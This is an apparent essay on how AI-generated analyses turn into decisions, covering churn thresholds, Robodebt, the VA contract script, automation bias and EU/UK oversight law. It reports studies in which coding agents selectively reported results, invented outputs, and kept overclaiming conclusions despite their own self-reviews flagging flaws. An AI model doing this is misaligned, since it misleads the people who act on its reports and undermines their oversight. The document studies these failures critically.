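A correct result can lead to a wrong conclusion, and even a correct conclusion can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the firm in the churn example uses software that emails every customer a discount if quarterly churn exceeds 9.5%. The four interpretations of churn gave 6.5%, 9%, 10% and 12% for the same customer behavior, and only the last two would trigger the discount.

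Whoever chose the limit probably had one definition of churn in mind. If the finance team chose 9.5% because churn by its own definition is usually about 9%, a tool that switches to the support team's definition will launch the discount in an ordinary quarter. The firm should therefore store the definition with the limit.

Even with a fixed definition, chance will sometimes trigger the rule. If each of 1,000 customers independently has a 9% chance of leaving in a quarter, the number who leave varies around 90 with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.09 × 0.91), or about 9. More than 95 will leave in about 27% of quarters, so the firm would send a discount roughly once a year even if nothing about its customers or service had changed.

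### What the number leaves out

Suppose that everyone agrees on the 10%. The manager, or the tool, could draw several conclusions from it, and each needs something that the query didn't return:

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the 10% |
|---|---|
| "Churn is rising" | Last quarter's figure, calculated in the same way |
| "We are too expensive" | The reasons customers gave for leaving |
| "A discount will keep them" | Evidence of how similar customers responded to a discount |

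Even if all three conclusions are true, the decision can still lose money. If a subscription costs $50 a month and the discount takes off $10 for three months, sending it to all 1,080 remaining customers costs up to $32,400. If it persuades 30 people to stay for another year, they bring in $18,000. The same conclusions might also support a cheaper decision, such as offering the discount only to customers who start to cancel.

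### The same estimates with a different verdict

AI agents often write the conclusion as well as the code. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, measured the two separately. They gave Claude Code (running on Opus 4.7) and Codex (running on GPT-5.5) survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed, and asked each agent to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did 20 independent runs under each of three prompts. In every run, the agent wrote a plan, carried out the analysis and wrote a conclusion, which the researchers classified as supporting the hypothesis or not.

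The first prompt was neutral. The second told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that it favoured tougher immigration laws. The third, the confirmatory prompt, told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code: estimates in favour | Claude Code: runs that concluded "support" | Codex: estimates in favour | Codex: runs that concluded "support" |
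|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | No detectable change | 5 of 20 | No detectable change | 4 of 20 |
| Confirmatory | 26.0% | 18 of 20 | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

An estimate counts as "in favour" here if it is negative and statistically significant. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359. Most of these, like most of the human teams' estimates, were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The stated belief barely changed each agent's average estimate, which was −0.007 instead of −0.008 on a standardised scale. Human teams with anti-immigration views averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

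The confirmatory prompt had a very different effect on Claude Code. Nine in ten of its runs now concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, although only about a quarter of their estimates did. The share of favourable estimates rose by seven percentage points, which could easily be chance with 20 runs. The prompt had asked for selected results, but someone who later read only the conclusion would not know that, and checking only the estimates would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

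Alizadeh and colleagues trace the change mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule sets in advance what will count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's plans contained such a rule, and none of those runs ended in a conclusion of "support". Under the confirmatory prompt, 12 plans had no rule, and at least ten of those runs ended in "support".

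Their figures also show that writing down a rule isn't enough. Of the 20 confirmatory runs, 18 concluded "support", including at least six of the eight that had a rule. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with ten under the neutral prompt. One run introduced a new rule after the results were in, on which "support" was the most defensible word because 16 of 18 effects pointed in the expected direction. But the 18 estimates aren't independent evidence, because they come from the same surveys and one quirk in the data can push most of them the same way.

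A firm can avoid this by having ordinary code apply the rule. If the plan says the discount email "worked" only when spending rises by at least 2% among all customers, a line of code can compare the result with that threshold and print the verdict. The model can still explain the verdict, but it can't change the rule to suit the result.

People have the same weakness. Among the 73 human teams, the share of test results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

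Alizadeh and colleagues also found the reverse, conclusions that held up while the exact figures didn't. In a separate experiment, the agents tried to reproduce 72 published figures from a 2014 study of the same question, with ten runs for each amount of information:

| What the agent received | Claude Code: exact matches | Codex: exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | Below 1% | 1.1% |
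| Description and published results | Below 1% | 39.4% |
| Description, results and original code | 100% | 100% |

With only the description, Claude Code still got the direction and significance right for 68.6% of the figures, and Codex for 77.8%. Codex's 39.4% averages runs that matched almost everything with runs that matched almost nothing.

Much of the difference came from choices that the published paper didn't mention. In the 1996 survey, for instance, an income of 999,996 meant the person had not answered. The original code shows how the study dealt with those people, but the paper doesn't. A manager who only needs to know whether sales rose may be able to accept such differences, but if a rule triggers action at 9.5%, a small difference can change the decision.

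### Why a stated belief mattered in one study and not the other

Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief was enough to make AI analyses of the immigration question diverge. Their results probably differ from those of Alizadeh and colleagues largely because the two studies measured different things. Miao and colleagues looked at the one result that each agent picked after ten rounds of searching, and in the first round they too had found almost no gap. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which would hide any tendency to pick the convenient one.

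They also compared one belief with a neutral prompt, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposed beliefs. If the two beliefs shift verdicts equally in opposite directions, comparing one with a neutral prompt shows only half the gap. The agents also ran on different models. Favourable verdicts rose under the stated belief from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. These rises may be due to chance, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

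An agent prompted to confirm a finding can supply a conclusion even when it has no result. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on published studies. With confirmatory prompts, overall accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.1% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 74.1% for Codex. But where the agents had previously reported, correctly, that they could not complete an analysis, they now invented plausible outputs and filled gaps with numbers from the published paper. A reviewer who checked only average accuracy would have missed this harm.

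Some agents are wary of selective reporting, but *Inference after coding agents* (2026) warns that their caution gives no statistical guarantee. It proposes rerunning the agent on many subsamples of the data. If the agent tends to report an analysis in the subsamples where it looks good and drop it in the others, the method can estimate how strong that tendency is and correct the reported statistics. Running the agent so many times would be excessive for a weekly sales figure but may be worthwhile before an expensive decision.

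### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

A report can mislead without stating anything false. If churn falls from 9.2% one quarter to 9% the next, a report can say that churn "improved to 9%" or that it "has barely moved from 9.2%", and a manager may well act on one description and ignore the other.

Balani and Panda found that the model they tested wrongly dismissed a real effect in 97% of responses when the user asked for harsh criticism. They also measured tone, which changed far more often than facts did. When a large study had found no effect and the user asked for positive signs, the model never misstated the finding, but the AI judge considered the tone distorted in 90% of responses. Requests for harsh criticism distorted the tone in 83% to 100% of responses, whatever the data showed.

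The model made no factual errors when another factor explained an apparent effect. But it didn't have to find that factor, because the statistics Balani and Panda gave it already showed that the effect had failed a check. An analytics tool has to choose such a check and run it.

Their figures also come from a single model, which they don't name, and from only one summary for each kind of data. The 97% is therefore how often that model dismissed one set of numbers, and the model might have dismissed another real effect less often when given the same criticism.

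Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, looked at whole projects. They turned published research into 100 tasks and gave each one to eight combinations of model and harness, which produced 800 runs. The agents had to plan a study, write and run the code, interpret the results, write a report and review their own work. An AI judge then read each run's code, logs, data and report:

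| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its own work and kept the conclusion anyway | 82.5% |
| The report overclaimed and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| The method didn't support the conclusion | 77.5% |

In one run, an agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting the energy that buildings use for heating and cooling. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The arithmetic was right, but the neural network had barely learned anything. Its R², roughly the share of the variation that a model accounts for, was 0.076, and the agent noted that such networks usually exceed 0.6. In its self-review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but the summary at the top of the report still opened with the 22.4% figure.

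These rates are less certain than they look. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, about 15% of the failures the judge reported were not among the experts' labels, and the judge missed about 19% of the failures the experts had labelled. Fei and colleagues don't give the judge's accuracy for each kind of failure, and they have less confidence in the group that includes the most common kind, because even experts find that group harder to judge. The tasks were also open research problems, where an agent has much more room to overclaim than in a report on last month's orders. But unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight combinations, so switching to a stronger model may not reduce them much, although invented evidence was much rarer in the strongest systems.

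Fei and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't depend on the model. If an agent calls a finding uninterpretable in its review, the harness could block the report until the agent changes the analysis or the claim. They did not test this. The agent might respond by writing milder reviews, so a firm that tries the remedy should also keep the first version of the review.

### What changes when software acts on the result

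A manager who receives an overstated report can still question it. If software acts on the report before anyone reviews it, the same mistake does more damage.

One reason is that software repeats its mistakes. Suppose ten clerks handle refund claims and one misunderstands a rule. About a tenth of the claims are at risk, and a colleague may notice that the clerk's decisions differ from everyone else's. If the same mistake is in the software, it affects every claim of that type, and there is no inconsistency between decisions to alert anyone. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry into AI, reports a similar warning from the country's Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, that AI can replicate human error on a large scale.

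Checking a result is also more useful before the software acts on it. An analyst can correct a mistake in a draft in a few minutes. But if the software emails 1,080 discounts at six in the morning because of a wrong churn figure, and the manager doesn't see the figure until nine, the firm must either honour the discounts or annoy its customers by withdrawing them.

The discount then changes the data that the firm will use to judge it. Some customers may learn to pause their subscriptions to get a discount, which raises churn if pauses count as churn. The discount can also look effective when it does nothing. If the true churn rate is always 9%, churn will average about 10% in the quarters that trigger the rule, because only unusually bad quarters trigger it, and 9% in the quarters that follow. The firm would see churn fall by about one percentage point after each discount and might decide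 to offer larger ones.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did not use generative AI, but it is one of the best-documented examples of a number automatically leading to a decision. The government wanted to recover overpaid benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age reports that the Department of Human Services took their yearly income from tax records and averaged it.

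Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, when they earn nothing. Their yearly income is $26,000, and the result, an average of $1,000 over 26 fortnights, is correct. But the conclusion that they earned $1,000 in each fortnight is false, and it makes an honest claimant appear to have hidden $13,000 of income while on benefits. The decision based on that conclusion was to send a debt notice.

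In one phase of the scheme, software calculated the debts and notified people. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes a Royal Commission (a public inquiry), which found "no meaningful human intervention" in either step. Recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, which could mean finding old payslips. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week shortly before Christmas 2016.

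Heavy public criticism had begun by then. But the government persisted until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

The scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people. Some went without food, and some died by suicide. In June 2026 a court approved $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. This was in addition to an earlier settlement of $112 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

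IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports the commission's conclusion that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. But a person who checked only the arithmetic would have approved every notice. The reviewer needed information that the averages didn't contain, such as fortnightly payslips, and time to compare it with the averages. Testing the method on even a few dozen cases with known answers would probably have exposed the problem before the first notice went out.

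In its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called on the agencies responsible to document their assumptions and data sources when they develop such measures, and on governments to make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts. The crucial assumption in this case, that people on benefits earn the same amount every fortnight, fits in one sentence, and many people who have worked irregular hours could have told the department that it was false.

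### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In the United States, a case from 2025 did involve generative AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, was reviewing its contracts with private companies. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then ran, wrote a script with the help of AI on his second day. The script used a language model to pick out contracts the VA could do without, which it labeled "munchable".

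ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and showed it to half a dozen experts on AI and government purchasing, who all considered it flawed. The model received only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. The instructions exempted contracts for direct patient care but didn't explain how the VA works, which contracts it needs or which ones federal law requires. A contract to maintain a gene sequencer for cancer research isn't direct patient care, so its label could follow from the instructions and still be a poor reason to cancel it.

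The script also got basic facts wrong. According to ProPublica, it valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. Those values would have totaled over $37 billion. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the repeated figure, and experts said the correct values were readily available in public databases.

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, but it didn't cancel any by itself. Lavingia gave the list to VA employees, and he said nobody ended a contract without human review. He also said staff later corrected the errors in the values. The VA described several rounds of review by contract specialists and senior staff, but many people inside the department told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff had sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the justification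 to 255 characters. It is unclear whether those limits still applied to the contracts the script flagged.

The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in all, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them on the script's list, including the one for the gene sequencer. That overlap doesn't prove the script caused the cancellations, because officials might have chosen some of those contracts anyway. According to ProPublica, two senators who asked for an investigation complained that a contract list from the VA was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies". Without a record of what each reviewer saw and why they agreed, nobody outside the department can tell whether reviewers corrected the script's results or mostly accepted them.

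Lavingia was blunt about how others should use the script: "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

### When automation is reasonable

Neither case is an argument against all automated decisions. According to the Senate inquiry's chapter, they can be more efficient, accurate and consistent than decisions by people. They include systems as simple as one that calculates a payment from a formula in law. Software is also easier to test than a clerk, because a firm can run a rule on 10,000 old cases in an afternoon and compare how it treats different groups. One witness, Anton van den Hengel, argued that this makes bias in AI easier to correct than bias in people. A research centre on automated decisions replied that even the largest technology companies still struggle to correct it.

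Automation makes most sense when a decision is routine and easy to undo, its specification is fixed, and someone soon finds out if it was wrong:

| Automatic decision | Can it be undone? | Is the specification fixed? | Does a mistake show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order paper when fewer than 20 boxes are left | Yes, the firm can return the boxes | Yes | Yes, the cupboard is too full or empty |
| Send a discount when churn exceeds 9.5% | Only at some cost | Only if the firm has defined churn | Not without a comparison group |
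| Send a debt notice from averaged income | The money can be refunded, but not the distress | Yes, but it is wrong | Mainly if the recipient objects |

As the last row shows, someone still has to test a fixed specification on cases where the right answer is known.

An AI analytics tool that writes new code for every request has no fixed specification. The firm can still use the tool to write the first version of the code, which an analyst then tests and the firm saves and reruns each time. If the data change, for example because a new customer status appears, the program should stop and alert someone instead of guessing what the status means.

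Whether a person should check each case depends on what a mistake costs. A check is worth its price if

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, r is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches, L is the loss from a wrong decision that goes ahead, and c is the cost of the check. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of them and a check costs $10, checking pays when a mistake costs more than about $714. A surplus box of paper is far below that, and a false debt of several thousand dollars is far above it. The formula treats each mistake as separate, however. If one wrong definition affects thousands of cases, it is much cheaper to check the definition once, before the first decision.

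The Law Council of Australia recommended to the inquiry that people audit a random sample of the decisions that run without individual checks. Such audits work especially well for errors that automation repeats. If a wrong definition affects 30% of cases, a random sample of ten will contain at least one affected case 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). An error that affects 1% of cases would take about 300 checks to find with similar confidence. In either case, the auditor needs information that the software didn't use, such as the payslips in Robodebt.

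Monitoring can be difficult. The firm could test the churn discount by sending it to a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves. With 540 people in each, the standard error of the difference in churn is about 1.7 percentage points. The firm would need about a dozen rounds before it was likely to detect a true effect of one point, which would take more than a decade if the rule triggers about once a year. The firm would do better to use the 9.5% as an alert and let the manager find out why customers are leaving before anyone sends a discount.

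## What a human in the loop has to be able to do

A human in the loop is a person who must give a judgement before anyone acts on a result. If the firm in the churn example treats 9.5% as an alert and a manager then decides whether to send discounts, that manager is in the loop. Companies also use the phrase for looser arrangements, in which a person only watches the software or checks its decisions later:

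| Form | How it works | In the churn example |
|---|---|---|
| Review before action | Nothing happens until a person approves it | The manager reads the analysis and then releases the emails |
| Supervision with power to stop | The software acts while a person watches and can halt it | The emails go out in batches, and the manager can stop the next one |
| Review after the fact | A person examines decisions after the software has acted | The manager checks a sample a month later, or a customer complains |

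Supervision works only if the person can notice a problem before the software has finished. If the software sends 1,080 emails within a minute, a stop button is useless, but at 50 an hour a manager has most of a day to use it. Review after the fact comes too late to prevent the first mistakes, but it can prevent later ones, and the reviewer may have information that didn't exist when the software acted, such as a complaint.

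### A manager with 200 reports a day

A person who reviews an AI-generated analysis before anyone acts on it needs enough information, competence, time and authority to refuse it. A manager who must approve 200 AI-written reports a day, for example, is unlikely to have time to check each one.

Time is the first limit on what a reviewer can check. Someone who reviews 200 reports in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks, which is enough to read a summary and look at a chart. Comparing the definition with the request, reading the row counts and finding last quarter's figure might take 25 minutes per report, or about 83 hours for all 200.

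The manager may have plenty of information, because each report could come with its code and log, but nobody can follow a log in 2.4 minutes. The reviewer also needs to compare the result with something the tool didn't produce, such as the audited accounts.

Competence means both knowing the subject and being able to follow the analysis. If the 200 reports cover churn, pay, deliveries and stock, probably no one in the firm is competent to judge them all.

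Besides a "reject" button, the manager needs the authority to hold a report back because something looks odd, without first proving it wrong. The firm also needs a tolerable fallback, such as leaving prices as they are for another week. If every refusal delays a delivery and colleagues blame the manager, the manager will soon stop refusing.

The firm can check its own records for signs of trouble. If 5% of the reports are wrong and the manager catches 40% of those, the manager would refuse about four of the 200 reports each day. The chance of no refusals in a day would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. A month without one would mean the reports are much better than the firm thinks or the manager is catching almost nothing. The firm could find out which by planting a few errors and seeing whether the manager catches them.

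### The argument for human review

The usual case for having a person review results before anyone acts on them rests on four premises:

1. A result can be wrong without any sign that it is.
2. Only someone who knows the purpose of the analysis can judge some of the errors.
3. A person who sees the work catches enough of the errors.
4. The losses that review prevents are greater than its cost.

Premise 1 has the best support. Silent errors are common in tests of AI agents, and a query that counts an order twice gives no sign of the mistake. Software can flag such errors, for example with a row count, but only the ones somebody foresaw.

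Premise 2 is also true, but it is a reason to involve someone who knows what the analysis is for, not to send finished reports to a manager who doesn't. For example, nobody can tell from the code whether a churn figure should include paused customers. The person who knows is usually the one who requested the figure, and it is better to ask them before the code runs, when they haven't yet seen a result they like. Storing their answer as a definition keeps it for the next report.

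Sometimes the person with the crucial knowledge is outside the organisation. People who received Robodebt notices knew what they had earned in each fortnight, while the software had only a yearly average. A right to object lets such people supply information that an internal reviewer may not have.

### Automation bias

Premise 3 is the weakest. How often reviewers catch errors varies widely with the reviewer and the error. One reason they miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

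In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it. Psychologists call missing a problem because the machine gave no warning an omission error, and following the machine's bad advice a commission error. A manager who approves a report because it carries no warning risks an omission error.

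Experience helps a reviewer catch an AI's errors, but it isn't enough on its own. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience assessed about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced. They could all see the full image, so a lack of information doesn't explain the drop.

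Training people to be critical doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Half received ChatGPT's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half received it without those errors. The doctors given the faulty advice scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

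Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors as AI analysis improves, because the errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reading a report is a different task, but a manager who has seen 99 sound reports in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next one.

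### Green's objection to oversight policies

In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, says that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use such systems. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them.

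Green also argues that these policies can do harm. An agency may adopt a faulty algorithm because a person is nominally in charge of each decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the officials who chose the algorithm. Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review and reject the plan.

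Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check when they are made. A reviewer can check a sales total against the accounts, so human review should work better for many business analyses than for the decisions that concern Green. His demand for evidence still applies. A firm that relies on a manager's approval should be able to say what share of deliberately planted errors the manager catches.

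### When a person and an AI do worse together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) took a broader view in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The differences below are in standard deviations, so that the researchers could compare different tasks:

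| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Person and AI together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with an AI's help, but when the AI alone outperformed the person, combining them usually made the outcome worse. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. People presumably overruled too many of the AI's correct answers. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. These people were better than the AI at the task, and probably also better than those in the first experiment at judging when to trust it.

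Review should probably be divided by expertise. A marketing manager knows what a churn figure is for, so they are better placed than the tool to judge its definition. If the manager is worse at SQL than the tool, asking them to approve the joins will probably add little, and their corrections could introduce errors.

The −0.23 may not apply directly to data analysis. Results varied greatly between experiments, and in most of them people chose from a few possible answers instead of inspecting a piece of work. In the roughly one-tenth of results where people and AI created something together, the average difference was positive, though too uncertain to rule out no gain. The benchmark is also demanding, because a firm with a new question doesn't know in advance whether the tool or the analyst would do better, so it can't just choose the better one. Average accuracy also counts every mistake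 equally, while a firm may employ a reviewer mainly to prevent a few very expensive ones.

Nearly all of these experiments predate the wide use of language models, but a later trial found a similar pattern. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. The doctors often didn't use answers that were better than their own, which is the opposite of automation bias. Reviewers can therefore accept too much or reject too much, and telling them to be more sceptical may only replace the first error with the second.

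Premise 3 is thus true of some reviewers and some errors. A firm has to measure whether it is true of its own.

### What review costs and saves

Premise 4 depends on whether a review saves more than it costs, as with any other check. The expected saving is the error rate times the share of errors caught times the loss per error. Suppose that 5% of reports are wrong, the reviewer catches 40% of those, each mistake costs $2,000 and a review costs $25. The review then saves 0.05 × 0.40 × $2,000 = $40 per report, a net gain of $15. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the errors, the review saves $20 and the firm loses $5 per report. The review breaks even at a catch rate of 25%.

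A test with 20 planted errors is too small to show whether a reviewer catches enough errors for the review to pay. If the reviewer catches 80 of 200 planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate is probably between 33% and 47%, and the firm can be fairly confident that the review pays.

The simple sum leaves out the correct reports that a reviewer sends back. If that happens to 5% of them and each costs $100 to redo, the gain falls from $15 to about $10.

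Automatic checks reduce the amount a human review saves. Suppose row counts and other rules catch 60% of the errors before the reviewer sees anything. Only 2% of the reports are still wrong, and the same review saves $16, which is less than it costs. The reviewer may be just as good as before, but has fewer errors to find. A more accurate tool has the same effect.

The firm shouldn't necessarily drop the review, however, because an average loss of $2,000 can hide large differences. Suppose that a mistake would cost $500 in 190 of the daily reports and $30,500 in the other ten:

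| What the firm reviews | Saved per day | Cost per day | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 reports | $8,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Only the ten expensive ones | $6,100 | $250 | $5,850 |

At $60 an hour, $25 pays for 25 minutes of review. Reviewing all 200 reports would take more than ten full-time people, while one manager could review the ten expensive ones in just over four hours. The manager would have time to check them properly and might well catch more than 40% of the errors. The firm could test the code behind the other 190 once and then audit a sample.

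The 2.4-minute glance costs only $2.40, so catching just 3% of the errors would cover its cost if colleagues kept checking the reports as before. But they may stop checking once a manager has signed the reports off. If they used to catch 10% of the errors themselves and now catch none, a glance that catches 5% leaves the firm worse off. This is an office-scale example of the false security that Green describes.

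### Automated decisions under the GDPR

European law requires human review of certain decisions about individuals, whether or not the benefits of review outweigh its drawbacks. The oldest of the current rules is Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

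Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, the person affected can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. In those cases the law accepts review after the fact, and the reviewer hears from someone who has information the software lacked.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might seem able to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a woman's creditworthiness automatically, and a bank then refused her a loan. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. Otherwise, Article 22 might cover neither the agency, which only supplies a number, nor the lender,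 which makes the decision.

A score the agency regarded as a result can therefore count in law as a decision. The case concerned a score one company passed to another, but a firm whose own staff nearly always follow the tool's score shouldn't assume their signatures put it outside Article 22.

The EU is revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's original proposal would have changed Article 22, but the digital rights group EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations on the final text still lay ahead. The existing Article 22 therefore remains in force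 in December 2026.

### Oversight and logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and those rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The rules will cover systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

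The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to make effective human oversight possible. The people who do the overseeing must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

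This list covers information and authority well, and it combines review before action with supervision. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

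The experiments suggest that the duty to keep people aware of automation bias may do little to prevent it. The students showed the bias even though they could see the correct gauges, and Qazi and colleagues' doctors showed it even though they had taken a course. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the example of the 200 reports, the manager's employer sets the workload, so a warning from the tool's maker doesn't give the manager more time.

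The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For most uses, it doesn't specify what each log entry must contain, so a provider could perhaps comply without saving every query that the tool tried and dropped. A reviewer would need those queries to detect selective reporting.

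*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) points out that logs usually record inputs, outputs, errors and model versions, but not how people exercised their oversight. A log could show that a manager approved report 137 at 14:05, but not whether they opened the code or asked a question. Recording those actions would help an auditor tell whether the manager reviewed the report or only clicked to approve it, though having it open for a long time wouldn't prove that they read it.

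### The UK's reform

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement". This wording addresses the employee who clicks "approve" more directly than the EU's text does. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't qualify.

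The UK has also made such decisions easier to automate. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A company can now automate most significant decisions if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. On 31 March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance.

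The same section contains a much weaker standard for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". A manager with 200 reports and 2.4 minutes for each would meet that standard, because the opportunity exists. If the reports were decisions about individual customers, the manager's involvement would be much less certain to count as meaningful.

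### Which analyses the law reaches

Most work with AI analytics tools falls outside these rules on human review because it doesn't produce a significant decision about an individual. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the list of uses in Annex III is exhaustive. They also state that high-risk status depends on a system's intended purpose, so adding a human reviewer doesn't remove it. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people.

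The Commission gives examples in its online guides, the European Commission's *Essential Services* and the European Commission's *Employment*. The table applies them and Article 22 to some typical uses. The entries for Article 22 are a reading of its text, and a court could disagree in a particular case:

| Use | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly churn report | No, it decides nothing about an individual | No |
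| Personalised discount offers | Probably not, the effect is too small | No, if they play no part in assessing credit |
| Automatic credit score that a bank relies on for loans | Yes, after SCHUFA | Yes |
| Flagging benefit claims for a case handler to investigate | Depends on how far the handler relies on the flag | Yes |
| Scoring workers and allotting their shifts | Probably, if it affects their pay and nobody reviews it | Yes |
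| Monthly attendance report for managers | No | Exempt, if it only compiles existing records |

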